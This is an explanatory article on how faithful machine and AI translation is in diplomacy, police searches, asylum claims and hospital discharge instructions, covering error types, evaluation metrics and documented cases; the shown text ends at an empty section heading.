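# Faithfulness of AI translation in diplomacy, crises and other high-stakes settings

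## What a faithful translation is and how machine translation fails

Machine translation uses software to turn text or speech in one language into another. Governments, courts, hospitals and armed forces increasingly rely on it, often where nobody present can read both languages, so someone can act on a mistake without anyone noticing it. Human translators make mistakes too, so any assessment of machine translation needs to compare its errors with theirs.

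The original message is the source text, and its translation is the target text. Fluency is how naturally the target text reads. Faithfulness is how closely it matches the source text in meaning, force and tone. Engineers often call faithfulness "adequacy" or "accuracy". W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a glossary for people who grade translations, defines accuracy as reflecting the meaning of the source "with nothing added, deleted, or changed", except where the specifications for the job allow a difference.

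A text can be fluent without being faithful. In *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, Griebel and Underwood (2026) looked for a link between the two in 130,486 human- and machine-translated paragraphs from 106 novels. They measured fluency by how closely a paragraph's grammar resembled that of novels written in English, and faithfulness with an automatic score. The correlation was −0.086 among paragraphs under 100 words and close to zero among longer ones. They interpret this as a sign of a trade-off, but the correlation seems too weak to support that. If the automatic score tracks faithfulness at all well, a paragraph's fluency was almost useless for predicting its faithfulness.

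### What faithfulness asks for

A faithful translation must first preserve content, which includes the people, places, times and quantities, and the small words that connect them, such as "not", "unless" and "before". Replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent will not preserve all of this, because languages divide up meanings differently.

Modality is a good example. It covers the words that mark obligation, permission or likelihood, such as "must", "should" and "may". *The Deontic Gap* (2026) explains that writers use these verbs to separate what is required from what is only recommended, expected or permitted. "The vessels may leave" can mean that they are allowed to leave or that they might leave. German normally uses different verbs for the two meanings, so a translator into German has to decide which the writer meant.

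Stance is the position for or against something that a text expresses. "Administration" and "regime" can refer to the same government, but "regime" usually expresses disapproval. Wording also affects whether a text assigns responsibility. "The ferry sank" and "the patrol sank the ferry" can describe the same event, but only the second identifies who sank it. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), a study of English translations from Pali, counts both attributing an action to the wrong party and reversing a negation as major errors.

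Professional norms differ on how closely interpreters must follow the speaker. The *Code of Ethics* of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida requires interpreters to preserve the speaker's level of language and forbids them to alter, omit, add or explain anything. Conference interpreters, according to a glossary from the U.S. Courts, take on the speaker's tone and convictions and often adjust the speech. The courtroom norm is safer for a warning between two governments, because a recipient who cannot read the source text cannot tell what an interpreter adjusted.

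### How the systems produce a translation

Early machine translation systems used hand-written grammar rules and a word list. Later, statistical systems used a large store of past translations to pick the most probable rendering. Google Translate moved to neural networks in 2016, and large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, now do much of the same work.

A neural translation system splits the source text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes the translation one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the whole source text and the translation so far: p(yₜ | x₁…x_S, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where the x's are source tokens and the y's are target tokens. It picks a likely token, appends it and repeats until it produces an end marker. An LLM does the same, except that it processes the instruction to translate,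 the source text and the translation so far as one sequence. This procedure does not compare the finished translation with the original, though an operator can add a step that does.

Each word of a translation therefore depends on both the source text and the words the system has already produced. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured the share of each in a small English-to-French system. The source's share fell as the sentence went on. When they made the translation start with a random opening, even one token long, the source's share dropped sharply at every later position, and the system tended to continue from the wrong opening and neglect the source. Systems with more training data drew more on the source, which is a reason for particular caution with low-resource languages, those with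 little text available for training.

A system may still be using the source when it hallucinates. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) found that the pattern of source use is a better warning sign. A hallucinating system relies on a few source tokens and keeps relying on the same ones as it writes. Both studies examined dedicated translation systems, so neither establishes how today's LLMs go wrong.

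Current machine translation systems favour probable wording, so a wrong word usually fits its sentence as well as the right one would. Older software often produced garbled output, which put readers on their guard. According to WMT (2025), the field's main annual competition, machine output on generic test sets is sometimes indistinguishable from human work, but an occasional fluent sentence among good ones "may be seriously misleading". Such errors are hard for readers to catch. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, showed 452 museum visitors Spanish messages with English translations. Visitors with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but missed errors of meaning, which only highly proficient visitors detected.

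Most systems for translating speech first transcribe it and then translate the transcript, so if the speech recogniser transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", even an accurate translation of the transcript will give the wrong number. A transcript also loses intonation, which may be the only thing that distinguishes a question from a statement. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs*, a 2026 opinion piece, cites one study in which recognisers did 2 to 12 percentage points worse on other accents than on General American. It also reports that recognition of Mandarin tones fell from about 95 percent for isolated tones to 80 percent in continuous speech. The piece argues for keeping human linguists and selects evidence to support that position, and newer recognisers may do better.

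### Kinds of error

*Human Evaluation of English–Irish Transformer-Based NMT* (2024) gives the standard short definitions of three translation errors. A mistranslation does not accurately represent the source, an omission leaves out some of the source's content, and an addition puts in content that the source lacks. Transius, a centre at the University of Geneva that studies legal and institutional translation, also lists "opposite meaning" and incorrect data, such as a wrong figure or date, as separate error types.

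A hallucination is fluent text in a translation that has little or no basis in the source. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes full hallucinations from partial ones, where only some of the words lack a basis. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) adds a repetitive kind, in which the system keeps repeating a phrase, and notes that even a misspelling in the source can cause a hallucination. For LLMs, *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) extends the term to output in the wrong language, refusals to translate and irrelevant text. A partial hallucination in an otherwise good paragraph is much harder to spot than a refusal or output in the wrong language.

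A translation error of any kind is critical if it could change a reader's decision or cause harm. Specia's annotation guidelines, *Critical error categories and examples*, cover changes to names, numbers, negation, safety information and abusive language. Her examples include a meeting time changing from 8am to 8pm and "possibly" becoming "with certainty".

### One message, four small changes

The following is an invented message from one navy to another. The table shows, in English, what the recipient would read after a single change in translation.

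| Change | What the recipient reads | What the recipient should then do |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Unless your patrol vessels leave the area by 06:00, we may be obliged to respond." | Leave by 06:00, or stay and accept some risk; there is room to ask for talks |
| "may" to "will" | "Unless your patrol vessels leave the area by 06:00, we will be obliged to respond." | Leave, or prepare for certain action after 06:00 |
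| "unless" to "if" | "If your patrol vessels leave the area by 06:00, we may be obliged to respond." | Keep the vessels where they are |
| 06:00 to 16:00 | "Unless your patrol vessels leave the area by 16:00, we may be obliged to respond." | Plan a withdrawal during the day |
| "respond" to "retaliate" | "Unless your patrol vessels leave the area by 06:00, we may be obliged to retaliate." | Prepare for a punitive strike, and ask what the accusation is |

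All five versions are fluent. The change to "if" is the worst, since a recipient who wants to avoid trouble will now do what the sender warned against. With the wrong hour, a recipient who withdraws at noon complies in good faith, but the sender sees six hours of defiance. "Will" can also hurt the sender's credibility, because if 06:00 passes and nothing happens, the recipient may conclude that the warning was a bluff and take the next one less seriously. "Respond" could mean a protest note. "Retaliate" implies that the recipient has already done something wrong, so it changes both the stance and the assignment of blame.

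A faithful translation stays vague where the original is vague. The original gives no time zone, so a system that supplied "local time" would be making an addition. "Obliged" also matters because it presents the response as forced on the sender, which "we may respond" would lose.

Under Specia's guidelines, the changed hour is clearly a critical error, and "will" for "may" closely resembles her "with certainty" example. "Retaliate" is harder to classify, because the guidelines do not count a small loss of emphasis ("strongly recommend" becoming "recommend") or the wrong level of formality as critical. That makes sense for the product reviews and website comments among her examples, but less sense for a note between two navies.

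### What the common measures miss

BLEU, from 2002, compares the target text with a reference, another translation of the same source text. It computes the share of the target text's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) say its main flaw is that it penalises correct translations that use different words. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, add that word-overlap measures give connecting words the same weight as any others.

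In the patrol-vessel example, reversing the warning lowers the BLEU score less than swapping in a harmless synonym. With the original wording as the reference and punctuation ignored, the reversed version, with "if", matches 14/15 of the single words, 13/14 of the two-word runs, 12/13 of the three-word runs and 11/12 of the four-word runs, for a score of 0.93 out of 1. Replacing "leave" with "exit" instead changes nothing for the recipient, but the shares are 14/15, 12/14, 10/13 and 8/12, and the score is 0.80. The reversal is penalized less only because a word at the start of a sentence belongs to fewer runs.

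COMET replaces word-matching with a neural network trained on human ratings, and its scores match human judgments better overall. Its early versions were weak on details. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) generated 100 candidate translations for each sentence and used different measures to pick the best. One translation picked using COMET had a musician leaving his band in 1980 instead of 1970. Between German and English, 4.4 percent of numbers were wrong in translations picked using BLEU, 7.2 percent with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6 percent with a 2021 version. These are not error rates for ordinary output, because the method is designed to expose blind spots in the measures. Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023), in *BLEU Meets COMET*, reduced the weakness by combining the two kinds of measure.

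Any measure that needs a reference also depends on the quality of that reference. For its 2026 task on quality scores, WMT (2026) used references that were machine output edited by people or selected by software. If an error survives the editing or selection, a system that repeats it gains points.

Human annotation avoids some of this. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), bilingual annotators mark each error and give it a type and a severity. In the research version from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a minor error counts for 1 point and a major one normally counts for 5, so "if" for "unless" counts as much as five awkward phrases. MQM schemes often have a "critical" level above "major", but the researchers dropped it because its definition depends on context. That is reasonable for comparing systems, but in a crisis the harm an error does depends on context. Much of the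 data now comes from a simpler scheme that records severity but not type. According to *In the Blind* (2026), WMT's 2026 human evaluation contains 561,481 marked errors, each graded minor or major, so the labels cannot show how many involved negation or modality.

Annotators also disagree with each other. Almaghout and colleagues found agreement on MQM scores well below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. On omissions, one annotator's marks matched another's with an F1 of only 0.36, where 1 would mean both had marked the same omissions.

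Quality estimation automatically judges a translation without comparing it to a reference translation. A newly arrived message has no reference translation, so this is the kind of automatic measure its recipient could use. *M²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested two leading systems on translations with known hallucinations and omissions. The scores were dependable for very good and very bad translations, but fluent translations that kept only 30 to 80 percent of the source content often scored well. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on operator manuals for farm machinery, cites an adversarial test in which a strong quality estimator failed to detect that negations had been removed. The best critical-error detector in a 2021 competition reached a correlation of 0.55 with the correct labels for English to German, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

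LLMs as judges are the newest option. *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports that its LLM judge scored 651 Chinese–English translations far more consistently than ten human annotators. But a consistent judge can still be wrong, for example if it overlooks the same "may" every time. Finding the exact error also remains difficult. In WMT's 2025 evaluation, the best automatic systems matched human error marks with an F1 of 9 to 13 percent, while human annotators matched each other with an F1 of 47 percent. Lavie et al. (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, found LLM judges strong at ranking whole systems but weaker than reference-based measures on single passages, such as a warning to a patrol fleet would be.

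### Who translates for whom

When each side brings its own translator, a discrepancy between the two versions of a message can expose a mistake. A translator who serves one side may still slant the message. The Foreign Policy Research Institute recounts that local interpreters in the Vietnam War altered translations to avoid upsetting their American employers.

The two sides may instead share one translator, as a courtroom does. As safeguards, the Florida court's code requires the interpreter to be impartial, disclose conflicts of interest, correct any error they discover and speak up when an assignment is beyond them. An AI intermediary, meaning an AI system that translates messages between two parties, would be in the same position. If its errors leaned in one direction (a systematic distortion), they would not cancel out over a long exchange, and the two sides would have no second translation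 to compare.

Sometimes a reader, such as a soldier at a checkpoint or a patient with a discharge letter, translates alone with a tool. The sender may not know that software is involved. The reader can try back-translation, which means translating the output back into the source language and comparing it with the original, but has nobody to ask about a doubtful phrase.

Two governments with separate translation tools may have bought the same underlying model, or models with much the same training data. Both tools may then make the same error, such as turning "may" into "will". Comparing the two versions would not reveal the error, because they would agree.

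## Errors recorded in police, court and asylum cases

The most detailed records of translation errors in everyday use come from roadside searches in the United States. Police there need a warrant to search a car unless the driver consents or another exception applies. When a driver disputes the consent, the prosecution has to prove it, and a judge hears sworn testimony, often alongside video, about what each person said and understood. If the prosecution fails, the judge can suppress the evidence, keeping it out of the trial.

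### Consent through Google Translate

The best-known ruling is *United States v. Cruz-Zamora*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas in June 2018. In September 2017, a state trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora over a suspended registration. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English, so the trooper typed questions into Google Translate on his in-car laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen. The trooper typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", and pointed two fingers at his own eyes and then at the car. By the trooper's account, Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah, yeah, go". The trooper searched the car and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

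Google Translate's Spanish for "Can I search the car?" was "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" In English, "search" means to look through something, while "search for" means to try to find it. "Buscar" has only the second meaning, so in Spanish the trooper was asking to look for the car. Translated back into English, the question became "Can I find the car?" Two professional interpreters testified that the Spanish was a literal translation, but that a Spanish speaker would have to guess what it meant.

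The video gives this some support. Just before his "yes", Cruz-Zamora said in Spanish what an interpreter translated as "it is in front of the car because I'm going to look for it", and then "¿Cómo?" ("How?" or "What?"). He sometimes read the screen aloud, so "look for it" may have been him reading the software's "buscar". One of the interpreters counted nine times during the stop that he said he did not understand.

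But nobody recorded what the trooper typed or what appeared on the screen. The famous mistranslation comes from later entering the question the trooper remembered into Google Translate, so the Spanish that Cruz-Zamora read may have been different. The missing record hurt the prosecution, which had to show that the consent was "unequivocal and specific", and the court suppressed the drugs as evidence.

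The prosecution also argued that the trooper had relied on the software in good faith, since an officer who speaks no Spanish cannot check a live interpreter either. The court did not really answer this fair point. It held that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to learn a driver's name or destination, but not to obtain consent to a search, especially when more reliable options are available. I think a better answer would have been that a live interpreter hears "¿Cómo?" and can rephrase the question, and can later testify about the words used.

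*Commonwealth v. Carmenates*, decided by the Superior Court of Pennsylvania in 2021, concerns a spoken conversation held through Google Translate. In December 2018 a trooper and a driver, Vismani Canales Carmenates, passed a phone back and forth and took turns speaking into the app. If either man paused mid-sentence, it stopped recording and started translating. It left many of Carmenates's answers untranslated and turned one long answer into a jumble that began "you already see the see a bear for the girl the suitcase". A large toy bear was on top of the luggage in the back of the car, so a little of the content had survived. The trooper nevertheless testified that he had no problem understanding the answers.

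The trooper then asked through the app to "see" the luggage. Carmenates said "sí", walked to the car and took out a suitcase. The trooper pointed to a duffel bag instead and gestured for him to open it. The bags held about 39 pounds of marijuana, which the court suppressed as evidence.

Here the software may have translated the crucial request correctly. The trooper's own English wording troubled the court, because "see" is vaguer than "search", and Carmenates testified that he understood the request to mean "see". The trooper also had a Spanish consent form in his vehicle and did not use it. The trial judge had also considered matters unrelated to language, such as the trooper keeping Carmenates outside in December without a jacket. The case is therefore good evidence of garbled speech translation and much weaker evidence that a translation error produced the consent. It was also close,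 since three judges of the Superior Court of Pennsylvania had upheld the search in *Commonwealth v. Carmenates* (2020) before the court withdrew that decision and reheard the case with nine judges.

### Rulings that went the other way

In a 2017 Texas case, *United States v. Salas Antuna*, the court accepted a driver's consent to a search. According to Grosdidier's article for the law firm Haynes Boone, the trooper first asked in English, "Can I look? Can I search?", and pointed to his eyes and the trunk, which the driver opened. After that search turned up nothing, the trooper looked up the question on Google Translate, asked "¿Puedo buscar?" twice, and got "sí" both times. The second search found methamphetamine. The accuracy of the Spanish mattered little because the driver had already shown that he understood what the trooper wanted.

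In *United States v. Ramirez-Mendoza* (2021), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, police had used Google Translate to ask a driver for consent to a search, and the software used the verb "registrar" in the request. Techdirt's *Court Says Google Translate Isn't Reliable Enough To Determine Consent* reports that the judge was not convinced the translation was accurate, because the prosecution had offered no evidence that "registrar" means "to search". Slator's *Google Translate for Police Translation Communication* reports that the judge still allowed a large package of fentanyl as evidence, because police may search a car without consent if they have good enough grounds to suspect a crime.

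The most recent of these rulings is *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres* (2025), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit. A Kentucky trooper typed questions into Google Translate and showed the Spanish to the driver, who answered aloud in English. The driver nodded when asked for permission to search. His lawyers supplied screenshots in which Google Translate had translated "search" as the Spanish word for "register". The judges called this a "hypothetical concern" and found no evidence of mistranslation during the stop itself. They let the consent and the 108-month sentence stand.

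| Driver and year of ruling | What the driver read or heard | Signs of understanding or confusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salas Antuna, 2017 | "¿Puedo buscar?" | Had already opened the trunk after a question in English and a gesture | Consent accepted |
| Cruz-Zamora, 2018 | No record; perhaps "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" | Said nine times that he did not understand | Drugs suppressed |
| Carmenates, 2021 | A request to "see" his luggage | Took out a suitcase, then followed gestures | Drugs suppressed |
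| Ramirez-Mendoza, 2021 | A request using "registrar" | Did not protest or ask for clarification | Consent not proved, but drugs allowed |
| Ceja-Torres, 2025 | No Spanish wording quoted in the ruling | Answered in English and nodded | Consent accepted |

The results follow the driver's behaviour more closely than the quality of the Spanish. "Registrar" is an ordinary Spanish verb for searching a car or a suspect, though it also means "to register", and it is a better choice than "buscar". Yet one judge doubted it for lack of evidence, and defence lawyers in another case apparently offered it as an example of a mistake, while the Texas court let "buscar" pass. A judge who does not read Spanish depends on what the lawyers present.

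I also find the Sixth Circuit's reliance on the driver's demeanour unconvincing as a general test. The trooper had testified that Spanish speakers were obviously confused when they did not understand a translation. That may be true when the translation is nonsense, but someone who reads a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning will not look confused, because he does understand the sentence on the screen. If it had said "May I look at your car?", the driver's nod would have looked the same.

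Official forms can also contain translation errors. The Sixth Circuit relied partly on its own 2011 decision upholding consent to a house search even though the consent form used the wrong Spanish word for "search". With a printed form, a judge can at least read exactly what the person saw.

### An arrest over a greeting

In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself on Facebook beside a bulldozer in an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. His Arabic caption was a morning greeting. Facebook automatically translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him.

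Police confirmed that they arrested the man on suspicion of incitement and released him when the suspicion proved false (Magid, 2017, *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*). The rest of the account comes from the newspaper Haaretz, including that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Police would neither confirm nor deny the Haaretz account, according to *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (Arab News, 2017).

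The cause of the software's error is uncertain. Commenters on Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) discussed possible explanations, but none of them had access to the system. The caption was a single colloquial word, *yusabbihhum*, short for a blessing that means roughly "may God give them a good morning". Changing one Arabic letter gives *yudhabbihhum*, "he slaughters them", so the system may have treated an unfamiliar dialect word as a misspelling, though the expected output would then have been "slaughter", not the milder "hurt". Another commenter found a rare dictionary sense of the original verb, "to attack by morning". A third suspected that the system had translated the Arabic into Hebrew through English.

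The photograph seemed to confirm the threat because attackers had used bulldozers before, whereas context usually helps a reader catch a bad translation. The police discovered the mistake only while questioning the man. Any officer who read Arabic could have caught it in seconds, so this is one of the few cases where a human reader was clearly better than the machine and presumably available.

### Asylum claims

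There is much less evidence from asylum cases. The files are confidential, and most published examples come from one organisation, Respond Crisis Translation, a collective of translators who work with migrants and asylum seekers.

The most widely repeated example appeared in Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023). In 2020, Uma Mirkhail, a translator with the collective, was working with a Pashto-speaking refugee whose claim a US court had denied. The woman had said in her interviews that she went through a particular event alone, but her written statement seemed to mention other people. Mirkhail reviewed the documents and concluded that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

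This critical error is especially harmful because "we" reads as naturally as "I", so nothing in the English would have alerted the judge to a translation problem. The judge could see only a contradiction between two accounts, which counts against an applicant's credibility, even though the applicant had been consistent.

Outsiders also have no way to verify this error. Rest of World does not quote the Pashto, name the tool or cite a ruling, so the only evidence is one translator's account. She was well placed to know, since she could read both versions. Later accounts add little to hers and differ on some details. PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023) is an interview with the Rest of World reporter and Respond's policy director, so it is not a second source. Browning (2025), in the law review article *The Automation of Deportation?*, cites that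 interview but gives the language as Dari instead of Pashto. Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* places a rejected Afghan claim in "the past year", so either the case or the date is different. The Lowy Institute repeats the story as evidence of "systemic injustice", but one mistranslated pronoun is weak support for such a broad claim.

Accounts of this case tend to omit its outcome. Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* lists it among several cases that were eventually won after the organization's translators stepped in.

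A 40 percent figure may also have changed as it was repeated. In the Rest of World article, Muhammed Yaseen, another member of the collective, said he would expect at least 40 percent of decisions on Afghan applications to be wrong if "we rely on machines". A few months later Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, quoted Respond's founder, Ariel Koren, as saying that one of the group's translators estimated that 40 percent of the Afghan cases he had worked on had run into problems because of machine translation. This may well be the same translator and the same figure, with a guess about a hypothetical turned into a claim about past cases. Neither version is a measurement, so the figure is not a reliable error rate.

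The Context report can also be mistaken for several separate reports. OECD's *AI Translation Errors Jeopardize US Asylum Cases*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists five articles from the same week of September 2023, four of them with nearly identical headlines. The articles appear to be reprints of the Context story. According to the entry's AI-generated summary, the errors led to "wrongful denials", although the people Context interviewed could not prove that.

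The Brazilian applicant's case is better supported, because he spoke to reporters himself and some of the English on his form is public. Context calls him Carlos, a pseudonym. He speaks Portuguese and cannot read or write. He filled in his asylum papers in a California detention centre using a tablet's voice recorder and a translation app. Browning, drawing on the Guardian's reporting, gives examples of the resulting English. The app translated the name of his city, Belo Horizonte, as "beautiful horizon". His answer about the harm he had suffered read "YES THE GANGUE DO BURACAO TO SHOOT DEAD MY SON", followed by the statement that he had been slapped "in the police". The app had left "gangue do", Portuguese for "gang of the", untranslated.

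Carlos spent six months in detention. Samara Zuza, the translator who later helped him, thinks his first attempts to get released were rejected because of the errors. She may be right, but this is her inference. Anyone reading the form could see that something had gone badly wrong and could have asked for a new translation.

Another woman, who was fleeing domestic violence, described abuse by "mi jefe", which literally means "my boss" but is also slang for "my father". According to Respond, the software translated it as "boss" and she was initially denied asylum. A human translator unfamiliar with the slang could make the same mistake, but could also ask what she meant. Koren has also described wrong time frames and names translated as months of the year, and she speaks of "countless examples". Google told Context that it rigorously tests all the languages it supports, 133 at the time. The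 Justice Department and the immigration enforcement agency did not respond.

Respond supplies human translators, so it has an interest in showing that machine translation fails, just as Google has an interest in showing that it works. I still give Respond's examples considerable weight as evidence that such errors happen, because they fit what is known about these systems, which do worse in languages like Pashto and tend to translate idioms literally. I give much less weight to the claims about the errors' consequences, since an asylum application can fail for many reasons and the rulings are not public.

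Human interpreting may also be poor or unavailable. *Deportation by Language* (Becker, 2026) opens with an imagined Guatemalan woman who speaks the Mayan language K'iche' and only a few words of Spanish. Officials press her to continue in Spanish, and when she insists on an interpreter, she waits in detention for many months. For someone in her position, a mediocre machine translation into K'iche' might be better than nothing, provided everyone treats it as mediocre.

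Using a translation tool can itself hurt a person's case. Browning cites two Canadian immigration cases in which couples had relied on such a tool to talk to each other. In one case the decision-maker inferred that the language barrier was too great for a genuine marriage, and in the other that there had been a lack of effort to learn English.

### The rules and the practice

The European Union's AI Act has the most general rules. As Browning notes, it classes AI systems for "migration, asylum and border control management" as high-risk and requires their registration in an EU database. But it makes an exception for systems that perform only a preparatory task, unless they profile people. Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the translation of initial documents as an example of such a task.

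That makes sense for a birth certificate but less so for an applicant's own account of persecution, because the official assesses the translation itself. The Afghan claim would have failed at this supposedly preparatory stage. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it.

US policy has moved towards machine translation. In June 2023 the director of the Justice Department office that runs the immigration courts reminded judges that people with limited English must have interpretation in court. In a footnote quoted by Browning, he wrote that services such as Google Translate are "not sufficiently accurate" for official documents or for statements made under penalty of perjury, and that judges should not advise people to use them for court filings. Immigration court regulations also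 require translators to certify that a translation is accurate and that they are competent to make it. Software cannot sign this certificate, but a person can sign it for a machine translation.

In March 2025 an executive order made English the official language of the United States and revoked a 2000 order on access to federal services for people with limited English. In follow-up guidance that July, the Justice Department encouraged agencies to consider AI and machine translation as a cheaper way to communicate with these people. The changes remove some of the pressure on agencies to pay for human translation, but they leave open whether a court should accept a machine-translated statement as evidence.

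Immigration authorities were already recommending machine translation, according to news reports collected in *A Survey-Based Analysis About Consequential Risk of Errors and Ethical Complexities* (Wang, 2025). In a 2019 report, a US immigration manual described pasting text into tools such as Google Translate as "the most efficient approach" for vetting refugees, though it acknowledged that the tools might miss some of the meaning in dialect. In a 2023 report, the UK Home Office sent refugees a questionnaire of more than 50 questions to complete in English within 20 working days, and recommended online translation tools to those who could not. A government that gives this advice has weak grounds for later holding a translation error against an applicant.

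Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, discusses a British immigration tribunal case about a witness letter translated with ChatGPT. The case raised the questions of how much weight such a letter deserves and what lawyers should check before filing one. The original letter still exists in a case like this, so a competent translator can settle any dispute about the wording, which was impossible for the text on the trooper's laptop in Kansas.

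### What case reports cannot show

None of these cases gives an error rate, because nobody counted the translations that went well. Wang cites a survey of 2,520 UK public service professionals in which at least 33 percent had used machine translation at work, and 72 percent said their training had never mentioned it. If the roughly 830 users in that sample each translated one message a month, they would produce about 10,000 translations a year. A few dozen known failures, spread over several countries and most of a decade, are compatible with a very low error rate or a very high one. Estimating the rate requires checking a sample of translations whether or not anything went wrong, as the hospital studies do.

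The failures that come to light are also unrepresentative. In all five American searches, the police found drugs. A driver who misunderstood the question but had nothing in the car would have had no reason to go to court, so an unknown number of invalid consents went unrecorded. The cases are also biased in the other direction, because a defendant facing years in prison has a strong reason to say that he did not understand.

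Errors in asylum cases are similarly discovered only when someone compares the original statement with the English, and an applicant usually gets that comparison only by finding a group like Respond. Errors that help an applicant, for instance by smoothing over a real inconsistency, would almost never be discovered, so these cases cannot show whether errors more often help or harm applicants. Officials may not be checking very carefully either. The UK Home Office uses AI to summarise asylum cases, a different task from translation, and Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found that Home Office experts had checked 0.3 percent of the summaries over several months.

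The evidence is also old. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026) collected examples for interpreters in October 2026, but its three police cases date from 2017 and 2018. The stop in *Ceja-Torres*, decided in 2025, took place no later than 2023, judging by the appeal's docket number. The Afghan and Brazilian cases date from 2020 or earlier. A current language model, told that a police officer is speaking to a driver, would probably not choose "buscar".

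Since January 2026, police in Norwalk, Connecticut, have been testing body cameras that translate conversations in more than 50 languages (*Conn. Police Chief*, 2026). If the cameras also save the translated text, courts will be able to see exactly what a driver was told.

Better systems should make fewer errors like these, but the remaining errors are more likely to be hard to notice, like the "we" in the Afghan case, than obvious, like those in the Brazilian form. A drop in reported cases could therefore mean that translations have improved, or that fewer people notice when they are wrong.

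## Error rates measured in hospital translation

Unlike court and asylum cases, hospital studies can provide error rates. Most test translations of discharge instructions, the written directions on medicines, follow-up visits and warning signs that a patient takes home. Doctors often write these in a hurry, and a professional translation commonly takes days, by which time the patient has left.

Researchers typically remove patients' names from real instructions and run the text through a translation system. The better studies also obtain professional translations of the same texts. Bilingual reviewers then score both versions without knowing which is which. They usually give 1 to 5 points each for fluency, adequacy (how much of the information the translation keeps), meaning and the severity of any errors. In Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally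 Translated Discharge Instructions*, a severity score of 1 means that an error would harm the patient, 2 that it would impair care and 3 that it would delay care. The researchers call all three "clinically impactful", which roughly matches the definition of a critical error.

Severity scores are predictions of harm, and none of these studies followed patients to see whether a bad translation hurt anyone. The rates also depend on the unit counted, since errors in 5 percent of sentences are much worse than errors in 5 percent of documents.

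### Google Translate before chatbots

*Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) tested the tool on 100 emergency department instructions containing 647 sentences. Bilingual translators translated Google's output back into English, and clinicians compared the result with the original. They judged 92 percent of the Spanish sentences and 81 percent of the Chinese ones accurate. Errors that could cause significant harm appeared in 2 percent of the Spanish sentences and 8 percent of the Chinese ones. The study did not compare Google's output with human translations.

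A spelling or grammar mistake in the doctor's English multiplied the odds of an inaccurate translation by 2.6 in both languages. One doctor typed "low back stain" instead of "strain". An English reader would correct this without noticing, but the Chinese patient would have read about a spot on the back.

*A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) covered more languages. Twenty native speakers who did not work in health care read translations of 20 common instructions and explained in English what each one meant. The translations kept the meaning in 94 percent of ratings for Spanish, 90 percent for Tagalog, 82 percent for Chinese, 68 percent for Farsi and 55 percent for Armenian. Only two people rated the Armenian translations, so the true figure could be from 38 to 71 percent, but even 71 percent is far below the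 Spanish result.

The study's most famous error is an Armenian sentence that advised taking an "anti-tank missile" for pain instead of ibuprofen. Any patient would notice that mistake, so it is probably not the most dangerous one. In Chinese, the blood thinner Coumadin became "soybean", so a patient whose Coumadin level was too high read that her soybean level was too high and that she should stop taking soybean, and she might well keep taking the drug.

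### From a wrong verb to a wrong dose

In the worst example from Khoong and colleagues, a doctor wrote a normal-looking instruction to "hold the kidney medicine" until the patient could speak to a kidney doctor. In hospital English, "holding" a drug means stopping it for now, but the patient read in the Chinese translation that she should keep taking it until then. The clinicians rated the error as potentially life-threatening.

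Suppose that she takes one tablet twice a day and that her appointment is in two weeks.

1. The doctor thinks the drug may be doing harm and wants her to skip tonight's tablet and every one after it.
2. She reads "keep taking" and takes tonight's tablet.
3. The rest of the sentence is correct, including the part about the kidney doctor, so she has no reason to question it. By the appointment she has taken 28 tablets that she should not have taken.
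4. If she starts to feel ill, the instruction gives her a reason to continue.
5. The kidney doctor asks whether she followed the instructions, and she truthfully says yes. The doctor may conclude that her kidneys got worse without the drug and look for the wrong cause.

A patient who followed the mistranslated instruction would be at greater risk than one who forgot half her tablets. Only a comparison with the source text would reveal the mistake, as with the "we" in the Afghan asylum claim. The Spanish version was "keep the medication", which a patient could also have understood as an instruction to store it. The clinicians gave that version the same rating.

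### Language models against professional translators

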